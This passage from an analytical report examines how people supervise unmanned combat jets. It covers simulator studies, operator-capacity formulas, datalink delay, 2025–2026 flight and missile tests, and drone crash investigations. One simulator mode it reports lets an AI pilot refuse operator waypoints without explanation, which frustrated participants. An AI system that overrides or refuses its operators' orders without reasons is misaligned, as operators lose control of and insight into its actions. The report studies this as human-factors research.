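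After each scenario, the participant answered one question about it, such as which part of the area held the most ships. Participants answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly under the lighter load and 61 per cent under the heavier one. Under the heavier load, the aircraft also took more damage and the missions lasted longer. Some of the fall in correct answers may reflect harder questions, because 20 fast ships are harder to count and remember than 10 slow ones. One question per scenario is also a coarse measure of awareness.

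The AI pilot behaved in four ways:

- It followed a search pattern and obeyed any new waypoint at once.
- It treated a new waypoint as a request, which it could refuse without giving a reason.
- It steered around the ships' weapons and showed its planned detour on the map.
- It proposed a better search pattern, which the person could accept or reject.

Unexplained refusals frustrated people most, and in interviews they blamed the lack of reasons. But refusals did not clearly reduce their awareness. With the lighter load, people answered most questions correctly when the AI could refuse their orders, and they also rated their performance highest in that mode. Frustration still matters in a combat aircraft because an operator may repeat the order or give up on the aircraft. A CCA that rejects a patrol for lack of fuel should therefore send the reason with the refusal.

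Under the heavier load, awareness was highest when people had to review the AI's proposals. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that involving the person in decisions helps when events speed up. They may be right, but their evidence is thin because the significant difference they report under heavy load is between automatic avoidance and the basic mode. The MIT results suggest otherwise, since operators there became overwhelmed when the computer gave them more proposals to consider. The number of proposals and the time available to judge them probably matter more than whether the computer makes proposals at all.

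These participants were on board, could see out through simulated windows and did not rely on a datalink. A ground controller would have received less information, and all of it would have been delayed.

### Bad advice to fighter pilots

The closest of these experiments to CCA operations is a study by the simulator company CAE, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025). The participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator while commanding four CCAs from a tablet in the cockpit.

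Participants had to tell real air-defence radars from decoys. Each mission had five radar tracks. The tablet combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score for each track, and a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some scores misleading. Participants could check the readings of the individual aircraft, and after each decision they received a report on whether they had been right.

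Participants identified fewer tracks correctly when most of the recommendations were bad. They also followed a smaller share of the recommendations, so they evidently noticed the problem, but not well enough to make up for the bad advice. Their average trust was 2.4 out of 5 in missions with mostly bad advice and 3.8 in missions with mostly good advice.

Scielzo and Lin also report that trust depended on the advice given at the start of a mission and changed little when the accuracy of the advice changed later. This would be dangerous in combat, because an enemy could let the sensors work well at first and deceive them afterwards. However, the paper's text and its table of conditions give different orders for the good and bad advice in two of the four missions, so this finding is less certain than the one about the overall effect of bad advice.

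The reports after each decision probably made the task easier than it would be in combat, where a pilot may never learn whether a track the CCAs ignored was a decoy. Without that feedback, pilots would take longer to discover that the software was wrong. The study measured trust, workload and performance but not situational awareness, so it can't show whether participants misread the whole situation or only the confidence scores.

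Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, have published only preliminary data. Their participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter, attacked ground targets, refuelled in the air and worked with one drone. The automation helped to fly the Rafale, not the drone:

| Help with flying | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 14.4 |
| Simple autopilot | 13% | 13.4 |
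| AI that offers to take over | 8% | 12.6 |

The direction of the results makes sense, since a pilot who spends less effort on flying has more left for the mission. But Paul and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor any significance tests. They list two rounds of sessions, both in the order of the table, and used the same mission scenario throughout. If everyone flew the sessions in that order, practice could explain part of the improvement.

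### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Researchers often estimate an operator's capacity from how long an aircraft can manage alone and how much attention it then needs. Cummings and Mitchell started from an existing formula for ground robots and added waiting time:

number of aircraft = time left alone ÷ (time attended + time waiting) + 1

Time left alone ends when an aircraft's performance falls below an acceptable level. Time attended includes working out the problem and sending the solution. Time waiting includes the time before the operator notices a problem and the time it spends in the queue behind another aircraft. The added one represents the aircraft the operator is attending to while the others fly by themselves.

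Suppose each CCA can patrol for 300 seconds before it needs help, then waits 40 seconds for the supervisor's attention, and helping it takes 30 seconds. One person could supervise 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11 aircraft if there were no wait, but the wait reduces this to 300 ÷ (30 + 40) + 1 ≈ 5.3, or five whole aircraft.

Even without waiting, 11 aircraft is unrealistic because the operator would be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, each aircraft needs 30 seconds of attention in every 330, so seven aircraft would keep the operator busy 64 per cent of the time and eight would do so 73 per cent of the time. Seven is therefore the most the operator could handle, even if the operator noticed every problem immediately.

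The formula has no term for the datalink, but delay can be added to it. If the operator exchanges four messages with the aircraft and waits for each reply, a round-trip latency of 1 second adds 4 seconds to the time attended. The table compares this patrol with a closer form of control, in which each aircraft needs a correction after 20 seconds:

| | Patrol tasks | Frequent corrections |
|---|---|---|
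| Time left alone | 300 s | 20 s |
| Time attended | 30 s | 6 s |
| Time waiting | 40 s | 4 s |
| Aircraft per operator, ignoring waiting | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| With waiting | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| With waiting and 1 s round-trip latency | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| With waiting and a 30 s outage each time | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Latency reduces capacity by about 4 per cent for patrol tasks and 19 per cent for tasks that need frequent corrections. For patrols, failing to notice problems reduces capacity far more than latency does, so a better alert might help more than a faster satellite link. An operator who switches to another aircraft while waiting for a reply could avoid part of the loss, but would have to regain situational awareness after each switch.

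In the MIT experiment, including waiting time reduced the estimated capacity by 36 per cent at the veto level and by up to 67 per cent at other levels. Operators at the active level could not effectively control even their four aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many aircraft a particular person could manage.

Waiting time grows with the number of aircraft because the queue gets longer, so waits measured with four aircraft are probably too short for eight. The formula also assumes that all the aircraft are alike and work independently, which may not hold for CCAs in one formation. A single order could direct all of them, which would raise capacity, but one new threat could make all of them need help at once.

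Jamming could have the same effect. If it cuts off five aircraft at once and each needs 30 seconds of attention when the link returns, the last one waits two minutes, even if latency is low. None of these experiments tested such a case or varied link delay while measuring awareness. No simulator puts the operator's own life at risk, and the MIT operators were mostly students with about two hours of training. Professional crews would probably notice more, but they would also face an enemy trying to mislead them.

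## What the flight tests of 2025 and 2026 show

Unlike a simulator, a flight test can show whether a real radio, tablet and aircraft work together. Between October 2025 and early December 2026, operators on the ground and pilots in F-22s gave orders to unmanned jets, both CCA designs launched a missile, and software flew several CCAs in formation. All of this is therefore possible, but how reliably it works is much less clear because the companies and the Air Force have published almost no measurements.

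### Supervision from the ground

Anduril's YFQ-44A made its first flight on 31 October 2025 with nobody operating a stick and throttle. Cushman reports in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* that an operator launched it by pressing a button, then supervised while the aircraft followed its flight path and landed by itself. Jason Levin, an Anduril engineering executive, said the software managed the flight controls and throttle "independent of human command".

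General Atomics started more cautiously. It controlled the YFQ-42A from a ground station on the aircraft's first flight on 27 August 2025, an approach it called "crawl, walk, run", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. Within six months, its aircraft were also taking off and landing at the push of a button.

Automatic landing removes one of the strongest reasons for a fast link. The MQ-9 needs a team by the runway for its landings, but if an aircraft lands itself, the order to land can arrive a second late without harm. However, the Global Hawk was landing itself long before the YFQ-44A existed, and a first flight normally follows a simple plan. The October flight is good evidence that the YFQ-44A's flight autonomy worked that day, but it provides little evidence about mission autonomy. The Air Force did not disclose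 how long the aircraft flew.

A February 2026 flight of the YFQ-42A tested mission autonomy. An operator switched the autonomy on from a ground console and sent commands for more than four hours. The aircraft executed them "accurately", according to the General Atomics announcement in UAS Vision's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone with Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*.

The announcement gives neither the number of commands nor any figures for the datalink, so the four-hour flight may have shown that the aircraft tolerates outages, or there may have been none. If the link had behaved like the 95 per cent link in Pang and colleagues' simulation, which failed for about a second after every 20 seconds of service, it would have dropped out almost 700 times during the flight. An aircraft on a patrol task could have flown through all of these outages.

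Distance also affects what a ground-controlled flight can show. The Earth's curve limits direct radio to roughly this range:

range in nautical miles = 1.23 × (√antenna height + √aircraft height), with both heights in feet

With an antenna 50 feet up and an aircraft at 30,000 feet, a line-of-sight radio link reaches about 220 nautical miles. Many test flights can stay within that distance of their control station and do without a satellite. An operator using such a link has the same limited awareness of the situation as one on another continent, but almost none of the datalink delay.

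### Orders from an F-22

F-22 pilots have commanded unmanned jets in at least three announced tests:

| Date | Unmanned aircraft | Interface | Orders made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | MQ-20 | Tablet | Fly "a specific mission profile" |
| Announced February 2026 | MQ-20 | Autonodyne's Bashi | Manoeuvre, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol, engage a simulated threat |
| Early October 2026 | YFQ-44A | Probably a tablet | High-level directives for manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

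The first test was mainly about getting the equipment to work together. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes a tablet connected to a computer module called GRACE, which lets the F-22 run software from outside its original systems. Each aircraft carried an L3Harris radio. The description of the order comes from Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22. A "mission profile" could be a whole stored plan that the pilot started with one tap, so this test shows little about how well a pilot could redirect the drone as a fight developed.

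The second test covered a wider range of orders and left more to the aircraft. The president of General Atomics told The Aviationist that the software used onboard sensors "to make independent decisions" while executing commands from the F-22. It is hard to judge how much the software decided, because the phrase could describe choosing a heading to intercept a simulated threat or choosing which threat to intercept. A pilot would care far more about the choice of threat.

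The third test, in October 2026, used an actual CCA instead of a stand-in. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the Air Force plans to use the data for software integration and further testing. Crewed fighters had already flown beside both CCA designs that summer, but D'Urso notes that the fighters did not control the CCAs. A photograph of a fighter and a CCA in formation therefore does not show that the fighter pilot controls the CCA.

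All three tests paired one pilot with one unmanned aircraft, whereas the pilots in CAE's simulator commanded four. Testing with one aircraft is a sensible start, but it can't show what happens when two aircraft need the pilot's help at once and one has to wait.

The tablet may be the weakest part of the arrangement. Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president, tried one while flying in a jet. He said on a podcast in 2024 that "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and think about a second aircraft. This is one person's impression, but it deserves some weight because his company was promoting this kind of teaming. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works development division, said a touch-based interface might be the fastest way to begin experiments but was not necessarily the final answer. TWZ reported that the Air Force nevertheless included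 tablets in its proposed 2026 budget for F-22 control kits.

These tests provide almost no evidence about datalink delay. By the formula above, two aircraft at 30,000 feet can be about 425 nautical miles apart before the Earth's curve blocks direct radio, although radio power, the antennas or jamming may reduce the usable range. Even at 425 nautical miles, the signal takes less than 3 ms to arrive.

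### Commands through a satellite

In 2023, General Atomics had already tried a link that does not depend on distance, when operators commanded an MQ-20 through low-orbit satellites. According to Defence Industry Europe, the operators used a stick and throttle to enter commands such as which object to track, not to fly the aircraft by hand. The satellite link carried these commands to "AI pilots" on board. These were programs developed through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. They manoeuvred the aircraft around the chosen objects as those objects moved, and sent updates to the operator's head-up display. The operator could then give them a new task.

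This arrangement might suit a fighter pilot better than a tablet, because the pilot's hands stay on the controls and the replies appear in the forward view. It might also lead a pilot to send an order to the wrong aircraft, since the same stick would command two. A flight in which the operator had no other aircraft to fly can't show whether pilots would make that mistake.

Engineers on the ground also used flight data sent over the satellite link to retrain the AI pilots, and sent new versions back within minutes. Latency hardly matters for such a transfer. For example, a small program with a million adjustable values of 4 bytes each takes up 4 megabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second link can deliver in 32 seconds. But the new version may behave in ways the operator does not expect, and a few minutes leave little time to test it. This is acceptable in a supervised experiment but would be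 hard to justify in an armed aircraft.

The company's description of the flight does not give a latency, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier calculated estimate of 0.16 s for a round trip by low-orbit satellite.

Interruptions to the link may be a bigger problem than average latency. A low-orbit satellite crosses the sky within minutes, so the aircraft's antenna has to follow it and then switch to another. A 20-minute patrol would involve several switches, each of which could interrupt the link. When the aircraft banks steeply, an antenna on top of it also points towards the horizon, and the fuselage or a wing may block its view. The link could therefore be good in level flight but poor in hard turns, when an operator is most likely to want to intervene. Engineers could measure this effect by recording outages at different bank angles.

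Singsit reported in June 2026 that a team including the Air Force and Autonodyne had linked an F-35 to an MQ-20 beyond line of sight, using the same Bashi interface as in the second F-22 test. The test is evidence that one interface can serve two kinds of fighter.

### Missile firings

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

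The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes how the service built up to the launch in stages. The aircraft first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling. Engineers then tested the data connection between aircraft and missile, and the aircraft's response to operator commands in a simulated environment. An Anduril vice president told TWZ that during the firing, the company's software received a target track and an operator ordered the aircraft to engage the target.

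The sequence shows that an order can pass through the whole system and end in a missile launch, but it is much weaker evidence about the operator's judgement. A digital target can appear as a clean track, with no doubt about its identity and no airliner nearby. It also can't jam a radar or be hit by a missile, although engineers can compare the missile's path with the simulated target's.

Anduril called the July firing a "beyond-line-of-sight" strike. The phrase might refer to the operator's datalink, or it might mean that the target was out of the aircraft's own view and the track came from another source. The public description is too brief to show which is meant, and the test is evidence about satellite control only if the phrase refers to the datalink.

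Another unknown is how long the aircraft waited between the order and the launch. The Air Force said that the decision to release a weapon stays with a human operator. Gen. Dale White, who oversees its largest weapons programmes, also said that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the operator decides to attack and the software then chooses the moment. But if the software may take up to 60 seconds, a target flying at 250 metres per second can travel 15 km before the launch, compared with 250 metres during a one-second link delay. The operator would therefore have to keep watching the target and be able to cancel the shot.

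The YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 in November, also at a digital target. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the test was based at the Navy's China Lake weapons station in California. The YFQ-42A carried the missile in an internal bay, whereas the YFQ-44A had carried its missile under a wing. A bay helps keep an aircraft hard to detect on radar, but its doors have to open before the missile can leave, and that extra step can fail after the operator has given the order.

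Turkey and Australia have also fired air-to-air missiles from fighter-like drones (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Their tests were harder in that both missiles destroyed real flying targets. Turkey's Kizilelma used a radar-guided missile. In the Australian test, in December 2025, an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft supervised the MQ-28 Ghost Bat and authorised the shot. A crewed F/A-18F flying with the MQ-28 supplied the target data.

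The Australian test divided the work differently from the F-22 tests. The operator on the E-7A sat at a workstation and did not have to fly, while the fighter crew tracked the target. This should reduce the workload on each person, but the attack depends on links among three aircraft instead of two. One successful test can't show whether the lower workload outweighs the greater dependence on datalinks.

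### Tactics flown by software

The firings tested a single shot, but an air battle requires a series of decisions. Two groups of fighters that start 40 nautical miles apart and close at 1,000 knots will meet in 144 seconds. Before then, each aircraft needs a target, has to fire from a useful distance, usually turns partly aside while its radar continues to guide the missile, and then has to turn away before an enemy missile arrives. One person making these four decisions for each of four aircraft would have to make one every nine seconds on average.

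A satellite link could carry orders at that rate, but the operator would probably fall behind. Software that coordinates the aircraft could make most of these decisions for the operator. Shield AI's Hivemind took a step towards this on 26 October 2026, when it flew several CCAs together (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft also carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. The company announced the flight in November.

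This result matters for how many CCAs one pilot can command, because a formation that divides targets among its members may need only one order. Mistakes would then also affect the whole group, and an operator might find it harder to tell why one aircraft had turned away.

Coordination also depends on links between the unmanned aircraft. If one stops transmitting, the software on the others has to determine whether an enemy has shot it down or only its radio has failed. The others may leave its target alone or send a second missile at it. In the most informative version of the October test, engineers would cut one aircraft's links halfway through and watch what the others did.

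Software has been tested more in close combat. In a simulated contest held by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 2020, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. In 2023, software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Such fights within visual range are now routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

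These tests matter because remote piloting does worst in a close turning fight, while onboard software can follow the opponent without waiting for a link. The dogfights are less informative about supervision, because the safety pilots in 2023 sat in the aircraft and could take over at once. A remote operator would first have to understand the situation over a delayed link, and by then the aircraft's relative positions would have changed.

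DARPA's next step is combat beyond visual range. The distances are longer and the maneuvering is less rapid, but the problem is in some ways harder for software. The program in the 2020 contest had its opponent's exact position. At long range, an opponent may appear only as an intermittent radar track of uncertain identity, and the consequences of a bad decision may not appear until a minute later.

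One recent test dealt with part of this problem. In a flight that Rogoway lists among related reports, an X-62A with an infrared search-and-track pod used its AI software to intercept a T-38 jet playing the enemy. Infrared sensors measure a target's direction well but its distance poorly, so the software may have worked with less certain information than in the 2020 contest.

### Missing measurements

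The announcements of these tests mostly list what the aircraft did. They leave out the measurements that would show how well people controlled them:

| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Round-trip latency, typical and worst | Which kinds of order the link can support |
| Number and length of outages | Whether the aircraft had to act without its operator |
| Orders sent, rejected and misread | How often the operator and the software understood a task differently |
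| Operator interventions per flight hour | How much supervision the aircraft needed |
| Time from a problem to the operator's response | Whether operators noticed problems sooner than in the MIT experiment |

There are good reasons to keep some of these figures secret. An enemy who knew how long an outage must last to trigger the lost-link behaviour would know how long to jam. Counts of rejected and misread orders would reveal less but might embarrass a company competing for work.

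Competition also affects what becomes public. According to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025), General Atomics paid for its part in the October 2025 test and announced it during the Dubai Airshow, while competing with Anduril for a production contract. Lockheed Martin then said that it had "led and orchestrated" the same test. This doesn't make the accounts false, but it means that readers hear about successes far more often than failures, except for failures that are hard to hide, such as the crash in April 2026.

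Unreported failures can make an unreliable system look good. If a test has a 50 per cent chance of success and a company tries it five times, the company has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success to announce. There is no evidence that any of these companies left out failed attempts, but their announcements would look much the same if they had.

Even if every attempt became public, a few successes could not establish a low failure rate. Suppose that each trial has the same chance of failure and that the trials are independent. After a run of successes, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is:

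highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of successes)

| Successes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

By this measure, the two American missile firings could have come from a system that fails three times out of four. This estimate is too pessimistic, since engineers also have results from simulations, ground tests and captive flights, but those results are not public either. The two firings also used different aircraft.

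Long flights provide more evidence than single events. If the operator of the YFQ-42A never had to intervene in four hours, the true rate could still be as high as one intervention every 80 minutes, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence level that interventions happen less than once in 100 hours, the Air Force would need about 300 hours without one. A fleet of test aircraft can reach that total fairly quickly, so the Air Force may already have much better evidence than it has released.

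A flight in October 2025 showed that an F-22 pilot could command an unmanned jet without a major redesign of the fighter. Until then, it was reasonable to doubt that this could work at all, and a single demonstration is most convincing against that kind of doubt. The flight could not show that the pilot would still manage it while under attack.

### The exercise in December 2026

The Air Force is now testing CCAs in a larger group of aircraft, with four taking part in Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida that usually concentrates on networks and command systems. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* describes these as the CCAs' largest evaluations to date. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew there from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, about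 1,785 miles away.

That journey also tested control. One ground antenna can reach an aircraft at 30,000 feet within about 255 miles in any direction, so covering the route would have taken at least four antennas, even with perfect spacing. The alternatives were a satellite link, a controller in an accompanying aircraft, or a stored route that the software could follow without a link. Trevithick and Altman think crewed aircraft surely escorted the drones, partly because of the strict rules for unmanned flight in US airspace.

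The exercise should strain the operators more than the earlier demonstrations did. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Air Force unit preparing CCAs for service, said in September that it would be the CCAs' first live run through a complete attack sequence and their first offensive mission alongside older and newer crewed fighters. With more aircraft on the network, messages may compete for capacity, and pilots will have more tracks and radio calls to follow.

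Bartlett expected to learn whether pilots trust the aircraft, and he considered that as valuable as the technical findings. He gave basic examples of technical questions, such as "does the radio work properly?" and whether the button for designating a target works. Outsiders may not learn the answers. The Air Force told DefenseScoop it would "provide limited details" after the exercise, and it would not discuss the test plan or the results it hoped for.

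## What accidents and operating experience show

The Air Force publishes far more about its crashes than about its successful tests. After an expensive loss, an investigation board often establishes the sequence of events to the second, and its president then gives an opinion on what more likely than not caused the loss. Crews have lost Predators, Reapers and Global Hawks while flying by hand, while sending commands to an autopilot and while only monitoring the aircraft.

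The official causes of the accidents described here are broken links, wrong settings, faulty software and crews who misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. Steady datalink delay is not among them, but this doesn't show that delay is harmless. MQ-9 crews leave take-off and landing to a team with a direct radio link, so they rarely try the most delay-sensitive tasks by satellite.

### Mistakes at the controls

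On 7 June 2016, an MQ-9 over a Nevada test range slowed until its wings no longer produced enough lift and it stalled. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the pilot had concentrated on a checklist for handing over the aircraft and missed the warnings. The pilot then added power instead of following the stall recovery procedure, and the heavy aircraft spiralled into the ground.

Two later crashes also began with basic flying errors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* describes a take-off in February 2024 in which the pilot missed a throttle step on the checklist and then failed to add power. In September 2023, an inexperienced pilot crashed an MQ-9 into the sea after making errors that an overbearing supervisor made worse, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. Software that manages speed and take-off power could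 probably have prevented the 2016 and 2024 losses, which supports the CCA's way of dividing the work.

Mixing automation with hand-flying creates a different risk. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on an MQ-9 landing at Kanoya, Japan, on 22 August 2023 gives this sequence:

| Time after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Pilot moves the throttle to idle |
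| 3 s | Uplink fails, and the aircraft applies full power to climb away |
| 12 s | Aircraft lifts off again |
| 18 s | Uplink returns, and the engine drops to idle to match the pilot's throttle |
| 22 s | Aircraft stops climbing and stalls |
| 29 s | Pilot applies full power and pitches up too steeply |
| 33 s | Aircraft hits the runway |

The board blamed the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure. The pilot should have pushed the throttle forward to match what the aircraft was doing, or switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft stayed on autopilot. The pilot had 15 seconds to do either. The crew had a loud tone, a red warning and a sudden change of camera picture to alert them. They had experienced link problems daily, and the pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the MQ-9. Recordings nevertheless indicate that the crew saw the aircraft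 going around without realising that its lost-link software was in control.

Better software could also have saved the aircraft, for example by keeping the power on until the pilot's throttle matched it or the pilot confirmed the takeover. The MQ-9 already had a version of this protection. If the aircraft had been flying automatically before the link broke, the link's return did not restore manual control. The pilot had planned an automatic landing but took over because the approach was too high.

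High-level tasking removes the risk of forgetting the throttle, but the operator can still misjudge what the aircraft will do. If a CCA loses its link, turns for home and then regains the link, it needs a rule for whether to resume its patrol or wait for the operator to confirm. An operator who expects the wrong one could be as surprised as the crew at Kanoya.

### Keeping a lost-link plan current

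Cantwell writes that the link is certain to be interrupted, usually at the worst moment. While the link works, pilots can change the route or overrule the automation. Once it fails, they depend on a lost-link plan that may be out of date, for example because a storm has moved into the holding area. In Cantwell's example, an aircraft has orders to hold for three hours before going home but fuel for only two, so it would circle until the engine stopped.

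Switching to a backup link can make it harder to avoid a nearby border. If the main link fails, the RQ-4D tries the alternatives, and until one connects it keeps following the pilot's last command. At 350 knots, it covers about 180 metres during a one-second delay, but almost 3 nautical miles if the switch takes 30 seconds. It also banks at less than 20 degrees, so its turns often have a radius of more than 5 miles. An aircraft heading straight for the border could therefore get more than 5 miles closer while turning parallel to it. In an F-16, Cantwell could avoid the border with a hard turn at 4 to 5 g.

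One solution is to switch off the backup links, so that the pilot either has immediate control or knows that the aircraft has started its lost-link turn away from the border. This makes control somewhat less reliable but more predictable, which is sensible when a few miles matter more than finishing the mission.

The aircraft could monitor borders and threats itself, but Cantwell says each new sensor or data connection costs millions of dollars to build and certify. Keeping a person involved is often cheaper. That argument is much weaker for CCAs, because one person commanding several aircraft must keep several lost-link plans current, possibly while flying a fighter.

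An MQ-9 had already crashed in much the way Cantwell describes. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of the loss on 6 May 2017, the crew flying by satellite handed the aircraft to a landing crew near the airfield. The landing pilot sent a new lost-link plan, and a message on the screen briefly indicated that the plan was transmitting, but the aircraft never received it. The pilot then switched off the aircraft's satellite modem so that the satellite crew could move on to other work, and later changed the plan's altitude without resending the plan.

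About 22 minutes after the handover, high-power transmissions from another MQ-9, which was on the ground, drowned out the downlink, and the landing crew could no longer see what their aircraft was doing. They followed the emergency procedure and switched off the uplink, which made the aircraft start its lost-link plan.

The MQ-9 flew the old plan, which led far back into the mission area before returning because the satellite crew had not deleted the waypoints the aircraft had already passed. The plan also kept the aircraft's direct-radio downlink off until it neared the airfield. The satellite crew couldn't take over because only a command by direct radio could restart the modem. Another MQ-9's camera followed the aircraft for part of its flight, but nobody could redirect the first aircraft, which ran out of fuel two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed.

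The board named the interference and the missing plan as the causes. It listed two common habits as contributing factors: switching off the modem before landing and leaving old waypoints in the plan. The crews could have avoided the loss by dropping either habit or by sending the new plan again. Simple software checks could also have helped, with the aircraft confirming that it had received the plan and the control station comparing the length of the route with the remaining fuel.

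A downlink can also fail while the uplink keeps working, which does not trigger the aircraft's lost-link plan. On 2 February 2016, an MQ-1 Predator crew lost usable data from their aircraft but kept sending commands. The aircraft responded to them, rolled and yawed to the left, and entered a spin. U.S. Air Force investigators blamed the crew for not following the checklist for a lost downlink.

Sometimes the lost-link plan doesn't run. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) reports that an MQ-1 lost its satellite link over south-eastern Turkey on 21 August 2017 and crashed without attempting its emergency mission. Two weeks later, another MQ-1 lost its link, which its crew never regained. U.S. Air Force investigators had no wreckage to examine and could not explain why. Planners therefore can't assume that an aircraft that loses its link will follow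 its programmed route, especially if the fault that broke the link also damaged the aircraft's power supply or computers.

### Losing track of the automation

A Global Hawk that crashed in North Dakota on 6 August 2021 had been in trouble for more than an hour, so a second or two of latency could hardly have mattered. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, the trouble began when the pilot's workstation froze. The aircraft headed home on a pre-set route, but it did not descend as planned because the pilot had not cut the link from the ground station. It arrived too high and began a missed approach, the standard route for trying again.

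A second pilot and an instructor then took over from another station. The pilot sent an altitude override instead of a new route. This changed the aircraft's height but left it on the missed-approach route. It reached the start of its final descent about 4,000 feet too high. Neither pilot noticed, and neither knew that the missed-approach logic required them to start a new route at that point. The aircraft tried to land, overshot the base and hit a field 6.8 miles north of the runway.

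The board blamed the second pilot's choice of command and the instructor's failure to correct it. The frozen workstation and the first pilot's delay in cutting the link were contributing factors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, the aircraft would have landed by itself if the first pilot had cut the link promptly. Software could also have compared the aircraft's height with the planned approach and blocked a descent that the aircraft could not complete.

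CHIRP's *USAF RQ-4B Accident Report*, a commentary from a British aviation-safety charity, concludes that the pilots did not understand the control logic and fell further behind it. It adds that a pilot on board would perhaps have been less likely to remain too high. This accident is a more relevant warning for CCAs than a botched manual landing would be, because the aircraft was stable and obeyed a valid command whose effect the operators had misunderstood.

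In three of these accidents, cutting the link would probably have helped. At Kanoya it would have kept the engine at full power, in North Dakota it would have let the aircraft land, and in February 2016 it should have stopped the Predator from following blind commands. But in May 2017, cutting the link sent the aircraft away on an outdated plan. An operator can't judge whether to cut the link without knowing what the aircraft will do afterwards, and there may be no time to look that up once something goes wrong.

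### Faults in the onboard software

Onboard software can also fail too quickly for anyone on the ground to help. The Global Hawk lost near Lone Pine, California, on 21 June 2017 had four navigation units, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The crew had switched off two after take-off, as standard procedure required. One of the remaining two began to indicate, falsely, that the left wing had dropped.

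The software should have detected the error but instead responded to it by rolling the aircraft to the right. Within 5.5 seconds of the first false reading, the aircraft had rolled about 152 degrees and was nearly upside down. It regained roll control after 17 seconds but was already in a dive and still gaining speed, and it broke up after about 34 seconds.

The board blamed the false data and the software's failure to detect it, and found no evidence that human factors had contributed. With a round-trip latency of one second, the operators would have had about 4.5 seconds to notice the roll, work out that the navigation unit was wrong and send a command. They had no realistic chance of preventing the crash, but the people who wrote the procedure for switching off the other two units did. Both units were working normally, and the software would have given them priority over the faulty one.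 The board listed switching them off as a contributing factor.

A YFQ-42A from the CCA programme crashed on 6 April 2026, shortly after taking off from a General Atomics airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics changed the software, and the type flew again by 21 May.

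*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) reports that the fault was in a new autopilot designed for hard manoeuvres. The autopilot uses a method called non-linear inversion, which uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements needed to produce a desired motion. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, the calculation is wrong too. Stall speed, for example, rises with the square root of weight, so software that underestimates the weight by 10 per cent underestimates the stall speed by about 5 per cent. If the centre of gravity is further back than the software assumes, the aircraft will pitch more sharply than intended. The company has not said whether the software's values were too high or too low, or how the errors caused the crash.

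General Atomics' president told Trimble that the company's standard autopilot had accumulated 9.3 million flight hours, but the new one had made only about 43 flights. If those flights include the crash, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash rate runs from less than 0.1 per cent to about 12 per cent per flight. The software fix should have lowered that rate, but a few dozen flights are too few to measure by how much.

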